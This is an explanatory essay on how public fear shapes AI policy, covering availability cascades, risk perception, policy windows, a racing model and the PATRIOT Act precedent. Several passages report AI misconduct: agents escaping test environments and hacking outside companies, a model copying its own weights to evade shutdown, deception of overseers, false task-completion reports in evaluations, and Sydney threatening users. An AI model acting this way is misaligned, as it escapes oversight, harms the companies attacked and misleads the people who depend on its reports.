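# Public fear and AI policy: whether alarm slows useful research, and how to tell real dangers from speculative ones

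## The argument about fear and AI policy, and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy consists of the laws, public spending decisions and company commitments that govern how people build and use AI. People disagree about the role of fear in it. Many expect that a frightening AI event will eventually push governments into hasty laws and funding decisions that hold back useful research, as some say happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and after nuclear accidents. Others expect governments to do too little, because a danger can be real before it has harmed anyone.

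The dispute intensified in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, escaped supposedly secure test environments and hacked other companies, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026). An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers one message and waits for the next. The incidents added to public alarm, meaning widespread fear of a technology, justified or not, that shows in surveys, press coverage and political demands.

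### The worry and its four links

The strongest argument against fear-driven AI policy is that it delays research that could save lives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an open letter of September 2026 that AI could "cure most major diseases" (quoted in Honigsbaum, 2026, *Regulate or die!*). If he is even partly right, people will die because of each year of delay. An AI disaster would be in the news for weeks, but when a patient dies because nobody found a drug in time, the loss goes unreported and no official loses a job over it. On this argument, officials who answer to a frightened public will therefore restrict AI too much, and the restrictions will stay in force long after the fear has gone. *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind*, published by The Daily Economy, makes the same argument more briefly, saying that AI will not destroy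 us but fear-driven regulation might.

That argument needs four claims, and each can hold while the next one fails:

1. A salient event produces fear out of proportion to the danger.
2. The fear produces laws and funding decisions.
3. Those laws and decisions slow beneficial research.
4. What society loses exceeds the harm it prevents.

Critics who call fear of AI disproportionate have a good case in the press coverage of 2023. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) follows that coverage from February, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft's chief technology officer said that a company would normally fix such a thing as a bug and apologise to the customer. By June, after open letters about extinction, the cover of *Time* read "THE END OF HUMANITY". The coverage plainly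 grew faster than the events did, which suggests an availability cascade, in which a belief spreads because each repetition makes it easier to recall and harder to doubt in public. But judging whether a fear is disproportionate requires some measure of the danger, and experts do not agree on one. Honigsbaum puts their estimates of the chance that AI exterminates humanity at anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent, and even 1 per cent would justify a good deal of fear.

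Fear also has to lead to legislation, and it may not. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (May 2026) complained that the Trump administration was backing away from the light-touch framework it had outlined only a couple of months earlier, and that some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", meaning the way the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Officials may want this for a time without any statute following.

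Whether a rule slows beneficial research depends on the rule and on the research. Beneficial research here includes medicine and science done with AI, research on AI itself, and safety research. As an example of the first kind, Bregman's *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines safety research to include assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and developing methods of control. A cap on the computing power that developers may use for training would slow research on AI first and might barely affect a hospital laboratory that works with last year's model. A duty to report accidents would slow hardly anyone. A strict rule could deny safety researchers access to the strongest models, though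 alarm may also bring them funding.

Research on AI itself is hard to classify because people disagree about whether it is a benefit or the danger. Honigsbaum compares the warnings about AI with those about gain-of-function experiments, in which virologists alter a pathogen to study it, sometimes making it more dangerous. Defenders think this work helps protect people, while critics fear it could cause the next pandemic.

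The last claim, about net loss, is the hardest to support because it compares the research that would have happened without the rule with the harm that would have happened without it, and nobody observes either. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that extreme rhetoric can lead to stringent rules that "chill or cancel beneficial innovation". That may well be so, but the sizes of the chilling effect and the danger are both unknown, so it remains unclear whether such rules cause a net loss.

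### The opposing argument

People who worry that policymakers will do too little start from the same uncertainty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early risk making useless or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed.

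With most products, it is sensible to wait for signs of harm, because harm appears on a small scale first and people can notice and correct it. This approach fails when the first unmistakable harm could be the catastrophe itself, or when nobody can take the product back. Some developers, for example, publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Bengio and colleagues point out that no one can recall the weights once copies are in circulation.

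Governments also have lasting reasons to do too little. Developers bear only part of the harm they risk causing, have commercial reasons to withhold important information, and are rewarded by competition for moving fast. Public institutions build expertise more slowly than companies build models. Bengio and colleagues found that most measures for managing AI risk were still voluntary at the start of 2026. On this view, alarm is one of the few forces strong enough to overcome the delay. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) treats alarm as part of an ordinary reform cycle, familiar from cars, television and the internet: problems accumulate, the public demands intervention, and policymakers respond with rules based on documented evidence. The comparison supports the idea that alarm can be healthy, but it applies less well to sudden or irreversible harm, because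 cars and television did their damage gradually and left time to respond.

The opposing argument also has a weakness, because "we cannot wait for proof" applies to any catastrophe anyone can imagine. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire makes this objection in *Fear Is Not an Argument* (2026), where he calls the warnings of extinction vague and unfalsifiable, though he allows that they might be true. Anyone who wants governments to act before there is proof needs to explain which unproved dangers justify it.

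### Who holds which view

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues make the most systematic case that alarm about AI is a panic. They call it a "technopanic", meaning an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many critics argue soberly, but they object to appeals to fear that crowd out sober argument. One of their examples is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk who called for an end to all large training runs and for a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

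Others in this camp make stronger claims or argue on different grounds. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis describes AI as the latest in a long line of panics that all proved wrong. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some modifications, are enough because AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce or defence. Lind thinks lawmakers err when they treat it as a single technology. Adam Thierer, one of the writers on technopanic, argues more generally that experimentation should proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted law should deal with specific abuses (summarised in R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*).

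Riley, in *The Biggest AI Risk Is Foolish, Fear-Driven Policies*, argues instead from AI's modest powers, citing a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would profitably automate about 5 per cent of tasks and add roughly 1 per cent to the world economy in a decade. This is the weakest of the arguments against alarm, given what AI has since done in mathematics. It is also unnecessary, because someone can think AI is very powerful and still think that frightened legislators write bad laws.

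A second group wants regulation now so that no disaster discredits the technology. An early-2025 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, warns of an AI "Chernobyl moment" after which public backlash would bring burdensome rules and delay drug discovery, among other things. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, draws a comparison with the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the world's interest in airships. Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* quotes his view that AI runs a real risk of a similar moment. These writers agree with the critics of panic that an accident leads to fear, and fear to stifling law, but they conclude that the accident should be prevented. To that end, the Just Security article recommends light oversight: government testing of the most advanced models, a central system for reporting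 incidents, and response plans agreed in advance with industry.

Bregman argues that alarm is overdue and that it makes sense to listen to the people who gave the wildest-sounding warnings, because they have forecast AI's progress well for a decade while the people who dismissed them have forecast it badly. That record is a fair reason to take the warnings seriously, but it covers only predictions of what AI would be able to do. Someone can be right about that and wrong about whether it ends in disaster.

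Several writers fit none of these groups because they think the public fears the wrong thing. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that blindly believing talk of extinction hides real risks, such as economic and social upheaval. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, sees widespread and multiplying harms, none of which involves human extinction. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considers anxiety about AI rational but the public debate of September 2026 irresponsible.

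### Observed, demonstrated and speculative dangers

Much of this disagreement depends on what people mean by a "real" danger. It helps to ask what kind of evidence supports each claimed danger.

An observed danger is one that someone has documented happening at least once. Attacks by AI agents on outside companies have been an observed danger since July 2026, when agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

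A demonstrated danger is one whose key steps researchers have shown in a controlled test, but which nobody has yet seen in the world. Many such tests are evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In one, evaluators give a model a checklist of unrealistic tasks and see whether it falsely marks them as complete. Frontier models, those among the most capable at the time, matter most because a new danger is likely to appear in them first. One demonstrated danger is that a model could spread to other computers and so survive an attempt to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues report that in at least one laboratory study, a model given the opportunity copied to new servers what the researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights. Outside the laboratory, models could not then reliably manage other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks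 of a company that rents out computing power.

A speculative danger is one supported so far only by argument, extrapolation or expert judgement. The main AI example is full loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Laboratory tests have shown parts of the necessary abilities, including deception of overseers. Full loss of control would require many such abilities to work together over long periods in the real world, and in early 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems fell short of this. Predictions about later systems rest on judgement and differ widely. The first edition of the same review, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), recorded that some experts thought the worst risks were decades away, while others expected severe dangers to public safety within a few years.

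Calling a danger "speculative" does not indicate how likely it is, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. In 2021 the most advanced language model in the world would answer "two" when asked how many eyes a foot has. That year Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a small research nonprofit, predicted that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks on their own, and Bregman counts this among the forecasts that came true. Anyone who had gone on to warn in 2021 that such agents might break into companies would have had only trend lines and an argument as support. The danger was speculative, and it happened five years later. One such case, picked out afterwards, proves only that a speculative danger can be likely, not how often such warnings come true.

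### False alarms and missed dangers

Policymakers raise a false alarm when they take burdensome action against a danger that would not have materialised, and they miss a danger when they fail to act against one that does. Given the same evidence, a government that acts more readily will have more false alarms and fewer missed dangers. A false alarm is not always a mistake. A precaution against a danger with a one-in-ten chance of materialising will be unnecessary nine times in ten, but it can still be worth taking, just as fire insurance can be worth buying.

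Critics already claim that some AI law responds to false alarms. The European Union's AI Act led Anthropic to put a hidden statistical mark in the text its models write. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, says that the Act addresses a threat that "never really materialized" and that it mostly burdens honest users. Whether he is right depends on which threat is meant. Bengio and colleagues say that the use of AI-generated content for fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common it is remain scarce.

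Lewis offers a longer list from outside AI. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine that never came, and in the early 1970s writers called a world of 4 billion people unsustainable; it now holds 8 billion. Lewis also includes a pundit who warned in 2019 that a coming pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and contrasts this with Covid-19's toll of 7 million over three years. On those figures, the pundit overstated the death toll but correctly predicted a pandemic within months of its arrival. A government that had shelved its pandemic plans in 2019 because it believed such warnings were always exaggerated would have been unprepared for a disease that killed millions.

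Sometimes nobody can tell which error a government avoided. Lemire recalls the Year-2000 bug, when computers stored years as two digits, so software might read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong on the day. Perhaps the repairs worked, or perhaps the danger was small all along. To find out, one would have to check how organisations that made few repairs fared.

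## Theories of how a frightening event becomes law

Few people check for themselves whether a waste dump, a pesticide or an AI model is dangerous. Most rely on what they remember and what others seem to think. If enough people become frightened, legislators may want to act, but they also need a bill to vote on. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have each explained part of how a frightening event becomes law.

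### How alarm feeds on itself

The best-known account of how alarm spreads is *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It begins with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge how likely something is from how easily they can think of an example. After a week of news about a plane crash, flying feels more dangerous even though the odds of a crash have hardly changed.

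In a cascade, people react to one another rather than each taking fright separately at the same news. Someone who knows nothing about a chemical hears three friends call it dangerous and reasonably concludes that they are probably not all wrong. She then repeats the claim, so the next person hears it from four people and is persuaded too.

Concern for reputation speeds the spread of fear. Once a danger to children is in the news, anyone who asks for more evidence risks looking callous, so doubters keep quiet or pretend to agree. Other people take this apparent agreement as evidence of the danger and become sincerely afraid. People stop mentioning reassuring facts in public, and eventually stop thinking of them.

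Some people start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs, and think that many of them believe what they say. They choose a striking incident, give it a memorable name and keep it in the news. The tactic can serve any cause. For example, environmental groups publicise oil spills, and companies that want limits on damages publicise the most extravagant jury awards.

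One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. By January 1989, halfway through a two-year study, its manufacturer, Uniroyal, had found more tumours in rodents given high doses of a substance that makes up about 1 per cent of Alar, but no increase in those given moderate doses of Alar itself. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, extrapolated from these interim results that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of an apple overlaid with a skull and crossbones. The NRDC had aimed for "so many repetitions" of its message that ordinary consumers could not avoid hearing it.

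The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the risk from Alar at one in 111,000, but by then apple sales had collapsed. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and Uniroyal agreed later that year to stop selling Alar in the United States. The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the NRDC's figure, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people.

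David Rall and Philip Landrigan, two specialists in environmental health, disputed that the panic was needless, writing in the *Washington Post* in 1998 that the episode rested on "solid science". When apple growers sued over the broadcast, a federal judge ruled against them because they could not prove its statements false, which did not establish that the statements were true. Still, Kuran and Sunstein themselves call a risk of one in 250,000 nontrivial. If the EPA's last figure is right, the campaign greatly exaggerated a real danger, which is a lesser fault than inventing one.

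Kuran and Sunstein chose their cases to illustrate regulation that followed a cascade rather than sound evidence. The cases can therefore show that the mechanism exists, but not how often public alarm goes wrong. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto a neglected problem. They also point out that the same process can hide a serious danger when worried people fall silent.

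If Kuran and Sunstein are right, the AI incident that changes public opinion will be the one that is easiest to picture and retell, which may not be the most dangerous. Separate groups may also form opposite beliefs. Kuran and Sunstein observe that the French widely accepted nuclear power while many Americans feared it, though the risks were the same. Countries could likewise reach opposite views of AI from the same evidence, as could AI engineers and their critics in the same city.

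### A cascade in numbers

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) used a simple model to show that even rational people who care nothing for their reputations can get stuck on a false belief.

Suppose a technology is safe, but nobody knows it, and "safe" and "dangerous" seem equally likely at first. People give their verdicts in turn. Each has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, which is right two times in three. Everyone hears the earlier verdicts but not the signals behind them. Each person weighs those verdicts together with their own signal and, if the evidence is tied, follows their own signal.

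The first person reports her signal. The second also reports his, because if it contradicts her verdict, the two are tied and he follows his own signal. Listeners can therefore work out both signals.

| First two signals | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both "safe" | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Everyone afterwards says "safe" |
| Both "dangerous" | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Everyone afterwards says "dangerous" |
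| One of each | 4/9 | The signals cancel, and the next two people start afresh |

If the first two people said "dangerous", the third says it too, whatever her own signal, because two signals outweigh one. Her verdict then tells the fourth person nothing new. He is in the same position as she was and does the same, as does everyone after him. Since a split only postpones the outcome, the probability that the crowd eventually locks onto "dangerous" is

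(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5, or 20 per cent.

In the cascade, everyone after the lock-in gives the same wrong answer one time in five, however large the crowd, because nobody learns anything from the later verdicts. One person judging alone would be wrong more often, 33 per cent of the time, but when people judge separately, their errors tend to cancel. If 101 people each reported their own signal, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. By the tenth speaker in a cascade, the crowd has locked onto one answer or the other 98 per cent of the time.

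The figure depends on the rule for ties. In the original model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a person with tied evidence tosses a coin, and their formula gives a 28.6 per cent chance of locking onto the wrong answer. The chance is higher under this rule because the second speaker sometimes repeats a mistaken first verdict despite his own correct signal.

By the same arithmetic, if the technology is dangerous, the crowd locks onto "safe" 20 per cent of the time. The model is not biased towards alarm or complacency, so anyone who dismisses fear of AI as a cascade has to consider whether earlier calm about AI was one too.

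People behave somewhat like this outside the model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), describes field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own signals. It also cites evidence that patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

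A purely informational cascade should be easy to break because it rests on little evidence. If it began with two "dangerous" signals, one public report of "safe", as reliable as a single private signal, cancels one of them. The next person with a private "safe" signal then has evenly balanced evidence and says "safe", and later people can again learn from what others say. If alarm about AI spread only in this way, one credible investigation might reverse it.

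Conformity is harder to break when it comes from fear of disapproval. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people are punished for deviating, conformity becomes too rigid for small shocks to break. Love Canal, another of Kuran and Sunstein's cases, seems closer to this pattern. It was a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In early 1980, when the story was on network news almost every day, the state governor set up an expert panel, which endorsed none of the reports of serious harm to health. Kuran and Sunstein say the panel's findings had no appreciable influence on what followed.

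### Why some dangers frighten people more

A cascade needs something frightening to start it, and people do not fear all dangers in proportion to their size. Sunstein later described one reason, probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. His 2002 article on the subject drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid various risks. To avoid losing $20, the median answer rose from $1 when the chance was 1 per cent to $18 when it was 99 per cent. To avoid a painful electric shock, it rose only from $7 to $10 over the same range.

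For AI, this means that a vivid account of catastrophe might create about as much demand for new laws if the chance of that catastrophe were one in 100,000 as if it were one in 100. But strong concern about a small probability is not always neglect, since a 1 per cent chance of losing 8 billion lives is an expected loss of 80 million. To detect probability neglect, researchers have to vary the probability and see whether concern changes with it, which they can't do with a poll that records only how worried people are.

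In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described "dread risk", which is highest for hazards that feel uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and harm people who get few of the benefits. People also worry more about hazards that are new or that they cannot observe. When several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, college students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while a group of experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed estimates of yearly deaths much more closely than the other groups' rankings did.

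Slovic also argued that people treat some accidents as signals of worse to come. A train crash may kill many people and change little because people understand trains, while a small accident in a poorly understood system can have enormous consequences even if nobody dies. AI agents that break out of a test environment fit this description well, since they are unfamiliar, seem out of control and suggest something worse. Fraud committed with AI already has victims, but it resembles older crimes, so on Slovic's account it should create less pressure for new laws.

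Scholars disagree about how far lawmakers should defer to public fear. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that mental shortcuts and social pressure lead the public to overestimate risks, and proposed giving more authority to experts shielded from politics. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) replied in *Fear of Democracy* that laws about risk always endorse some vision of a good society, and that expert cost-benefit analysis conceals this. In *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein answered that cultural differences in fear are a product of limited reasoning, and that people neglect serious risks as well as fearing trivial ones. Kahan and Slovic (2006) maintained in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that cultural outlook influences experts' judgement too.

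An expert count of deaths can leave out good reasons for fear. Suppose two technologies each kill an average of 100 people a year. One kills them singly, in scattered accidents, while the other kills nobody for a century and then wipes out a town of 10,000. It is reasonable to fear the second more, because a town cannot recover from losing everyone at once. With AI, a tally of harms so far omits whether the people at risk agreed to the risk and whether anyone could undo a mistake. Those are good reasons to listen to public fear, but they do not make a frightened person's factual beliefs correct, since whether Alar causes cancer does not depend on anyone's values.

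### Why the proposals already drafted matter

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined how disasters reach the political agenda. He called the disasters that do so "focusing events." Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and to officials at almost the same time. Because officials don't learn of it much earlier than everyone else, groups that normally lack influence get a chance to press their case.

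Birkland's definition covers an AI agent's attack on an outside company but not a gradual loss of jobs, however large. Some disasters might fit the definition without drawing attention to AI. If someone used a model to help start an epidemic, for example, investigators might never discover the model's role.

John Kingdon, another political scientist, explained in the 1980s why some events lead to laws and others fade. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, summarises Kingdon's theory as three partly independent "streams" of activity:

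- **Problems.** Focusing events, statistics and experience with existing programmes persuade people that a condition demands action.
- **Policies.** Specialists, often out of public view, draft proposals and refine them, favouring those that are workable, affordable and acceptable.
- **Politics.** The national mood, interest groups and the government of the day determine how receptive officials are.

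Major change can pass during a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political support coincide. A shock can get a problem recognised overnight and shift the national mood within days, but it cannot produce a workable proposal, which may take specialists years. The proposal that passes is therefore likely to be one that existed before the shock.

The case of Love Canal supports this. The EPA was already working on an ambitious law about contaminated sites when the story became national news in 1978. By 1980, polls found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned dumps, and that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for spending $1.6 billion over five years. Kuran and Sunstein regard the publicity as crucial to its passage. So fear helped determine when Congress passed a law that officials had begun to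 design before the panic.

Lawmakers may respond to a frightening event by passing a ready proposal that does not suit it. When TWA Flight 800 crashed off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, many people suspected terrorism. A White House commission took 45 days to propose extensive security measures, and within another month President Clinton had signed most of them into law, at an estimated cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year. Investigators later concluded that a fuel tank had exploded. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the measures may even have caused deaths, because they made flying slower and more expensive, which led some travellers to drive instead, and driving is more dangerous.

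The response to a frightening AI event therefore depends heavily on which proposals are ready. Schiff analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Most of the events and statistics they cited concerned economic growth or rivalry with other countries. Their proposals mainly called for more research funding, wider access to data, a larger skilled workforce and responses to military threats. The documents often mentioned ethical aims but seldom turned them into specific measures. They did so more for privacy than for inequality, perhaps because engineers could offer technical fixes for privacy. If a shocking AI accident had happened in 2020, officials would have found far more plans for speeding up AI than for making it safer.

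The options have since grown to include the light oversight that the Just Security article recommended and the drug-style approval that some US officials wanted in 2026. A frightening event could help either proposal pass, even if that proposal would not have prevented the event, and drug-style approval could slow research far more than light oversight. The proposals people draft in quiet periods therefore matter to anyone worried about hasty law.

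Kingdon's theory is easier to fit to past events than to use for prediction. After a law has passed, an analyst can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some political support, and say that a window was open. His claim that such laws draw on proposals that already exist is more testable, since a major law that officials wrote from scratch in the weeks after a disaster would count against it.

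### What counts as a warning shot

Many people who worry about AI hope for a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that people take as a sign of a larger danger to come. The essayist Gwern objects in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. Someone who promises to take a danger seriously after a warning shot therefore hasn't said what kind of event would convince them.

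A weak AI system that attempts something harmful will usually look clumsy or even funny, like a small child threatening to kill someone. Gwern's example is Sydney, the Bing chatbot persona that unsettled Kevin Roose in 2023. Sydney threatened users but could not carry out its threats. People who already worried about AI saw an early sign of manipulative machines. Others saw a bug that Microsoft could patch, or a joke, and shared memes about it.

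A near miss can make people less careful, because they may infer from the lack of harm that the danger was small. Gwern points to industrial accidents, where investigators regularly find a string of earlier faults that people had learned to ignore. People also cite the many close calls of the Cold War as proof that nuclear war was never likely, although they could support the opposite conclusion.

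This is a strong objection to waiting for a warning shot without saying what would count as one. Warnings can still be useful if people agree in advance on an observation, such as an AI agent breaking into an outside company's computers, and on what they will infer from it. Gwern also uses "warning shot" only for events that cause no harm, whereas other writers include limited disasters, which are harder to dismiss.

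### Why a shock may not slow a race

Even if everyone recognises the warning, competing developers may carry on. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

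- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the prize, π is the chance that the system is safe, S is the follower's share of the prize, I is the leader's investment, and D is the loss each rival suffers in a catastrophe. To decide whether to go first, a rival compares the payoffs from leading and following. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels out, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. The advantage of leading is therefore (1 − 2S)πV − I.

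Suppose, for example, that the prize is worth 100, the investment is 10 and a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000. The chance of safety is 50 per cent, and the follower wins nothing. The leader can then expect −460 and the follower −500, so leading is better by 40. If a shock convinces both rivals that a catastrophe would be ten times worse, the figures become −4,960 and −5,000, and leading is still better by 40. A shock that makes catastrophe look worse therefore does not change the incentive to race.

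Fear can also speed up the race. Suppose each rival thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and the other's only 40 per cent. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 1,000, the advantage of leading is 140, partly because the leader keeps the rival it considers less careful from deploying. If the harm is set at 10,000, the advantage grows to 1,040. According to Tan, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their pace with some version of this reasoning.

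The result assumes that if one side holds back, the other will deploy anyway. If both could hold back, each would get zero, far better than −460, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. A 2025 study for the RAND Corporation by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes rivals who have not yet started racing. Which model applies depends largely on what each side believes about the other, and a shock might change those beliefs, especially if it leads to an agreement that both sides can verify.

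Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a warning shot changes only beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be. An accident might equally persuade developers that their systems are less likely to be safe, and that chance, unlike the severity of a catastrophe, does not cancel out of the decision to race. In the example, leading stops being worthwhile once the chance of safety falls below 10 per cent. With a prize of 10,000, the threshold drops to 0.1 per cent, so the conclusion holds up well for developers who expect to win an enormous prize. The real-world evidence is limited. Tan notes that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction, but that would also have happened if their leaders did not believe the warnings.

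In the model, governments can slow the race by changing the payoffs. In the example, the advantage of leading disappears if the follower is sure of 40 per cent of the prize, or if the leader alone must pay a penalty of 80 when its system proves unsafe. Tan would make developers deposit the penalty before they deploy, since nobody could collect it after a true catastrophe. A warning shot could therefore slow the race if it were severe enough to make governments adopt such measures. According to Kingdon's theory, they are much more likely to do so if someone has already drafted the measures.

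## What governments did after 9/11, nuclear accidents and other disasters

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. People who warn that fear makes bad policy often cite the American response, which included a surveillance law, two large new agencies and a steep rise in security spending. Nuclear accidents, the hole in the ozone layer and Covid-19 are the other usual precedents, and governments responded to them in very different ways.

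### The USA PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the 9/11 attacks. The act made it easier for investigators to intercept communications, search property in secret and pass information between the police and the intelligence agencies. The Senate passed the final bill 98 to 1, and the House passed it 357 to 66.

Congress moved this fast by skipping steps. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee and helped negotiate the bill, described them in a speech on the day of the final vote (Congressional Record, *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001*, 2001). Senate leaders did not send the bill to committee, where members would normally have gone through it line by line. Attorney General John Ashcroft testified for an hour and three-quarters, and senators voted without his answers to their written questions. The two chambers also skipped the formal conference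 at which they usually settle their differences. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001*, adds that the government printer finished the text an hour before Congress voted, though that can be true only of the House, because the Senate voted a day later.

Much of the surveillance bill that Bush's officials proposed after 9/11 predated the attacks. Peter Swire, a law professor, had chaired a White House group that drafted a similar bill for the Clinton administration in 2000. In *Administration Wiretap Proposal Hits the Right Issues But Goes Too Far* (2001), Swire compared the two. Both bills dealt with orders that let investigators record who contacts whom, but not what they say. The existing rules dated from the 1980s and were written for telephones. To trace one email, investigators might need a separate court order for each company that had relayed it, so both administrations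 proposed a single order valid nationwide. According to eWeek, Senator Orrin Hatch said in 2001 that the Justice Department had asked for such updates for years.

Other ideas in the Act had failed before. In 1995, after a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed wider emergency wiretaps and a legal definition of domestic terrorism. The Senate set his amendment aside, and Ashcroft, then a senator, voted with the majority. The 2001 Act contained a very similar definition of domestic terrorism.

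Only part of the old proposals came back. The Clinton bill had paired new powers with new protections. Judges would have checked the facts behind a request instead of accepting a prosecutor's word, and courts would have refused to hear evidence from illegally intercepted emails. Swire found neither protection in the Bush proposal. It also included a clause letting the police monitor an intruder on a computer network with the network owner's permission. Clinton's officials had discussed that clause and left it out, and Congress had never held a hearing on it. Alarm allowed the administration to take the new powers from an earlier compromise without the protections.

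Swire thought that if Congress insisted on acting at once, the new powers should have a two-year "sunset", meaning they would expire unless lawmakers renewed them. Congress put four-year sunsets on sixteen provisions, but Leahy noted that the final bill exempted several contentious powers, including the wider tracing powers in criminal cases. Herman wrote in *The USA PATRIOT Act and the Submajoritarian Fourth Amendment* that by 2005 Congress seemed willing to renew all sixteen provisions with few changes.

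The sunset clauses forced Congress to revisit the law, though for years it changed little. In 2010 the judiciary committees of both chambers proposed stronger oversight, but Congress extended three expiring powers for a year unchanged, according to *USA Patriot Act*, a chronology by the privacy group EPIC. Liu (2021) explains in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* that one of the three, Section 215, let investigators demand "any tangible thing". In 2013 the press revealed that the National Security Agency was using it to collect telephone records in bulk. Congress limited the power in 2015, and Liu reports that all three provisions expired in March 2020, although they still apply to some older investigations.

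So the powers lasted more than 18 years, and Congress narrowed them substantially only after a leak. Powers can also expire without a careful review. Section 702, a separate surveillance power created in 2008, lapsed in June 2026 after attempts at a temporary extension failed, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames President Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to an unrelated voting bill, and warns that the lapse may be temporary.

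### New agencies and larger budgets

In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration to screen airline passengers. A year later it created the Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 existing agencies. A federal commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman had proposed a homeland security agency early in 2001, before the attacks.

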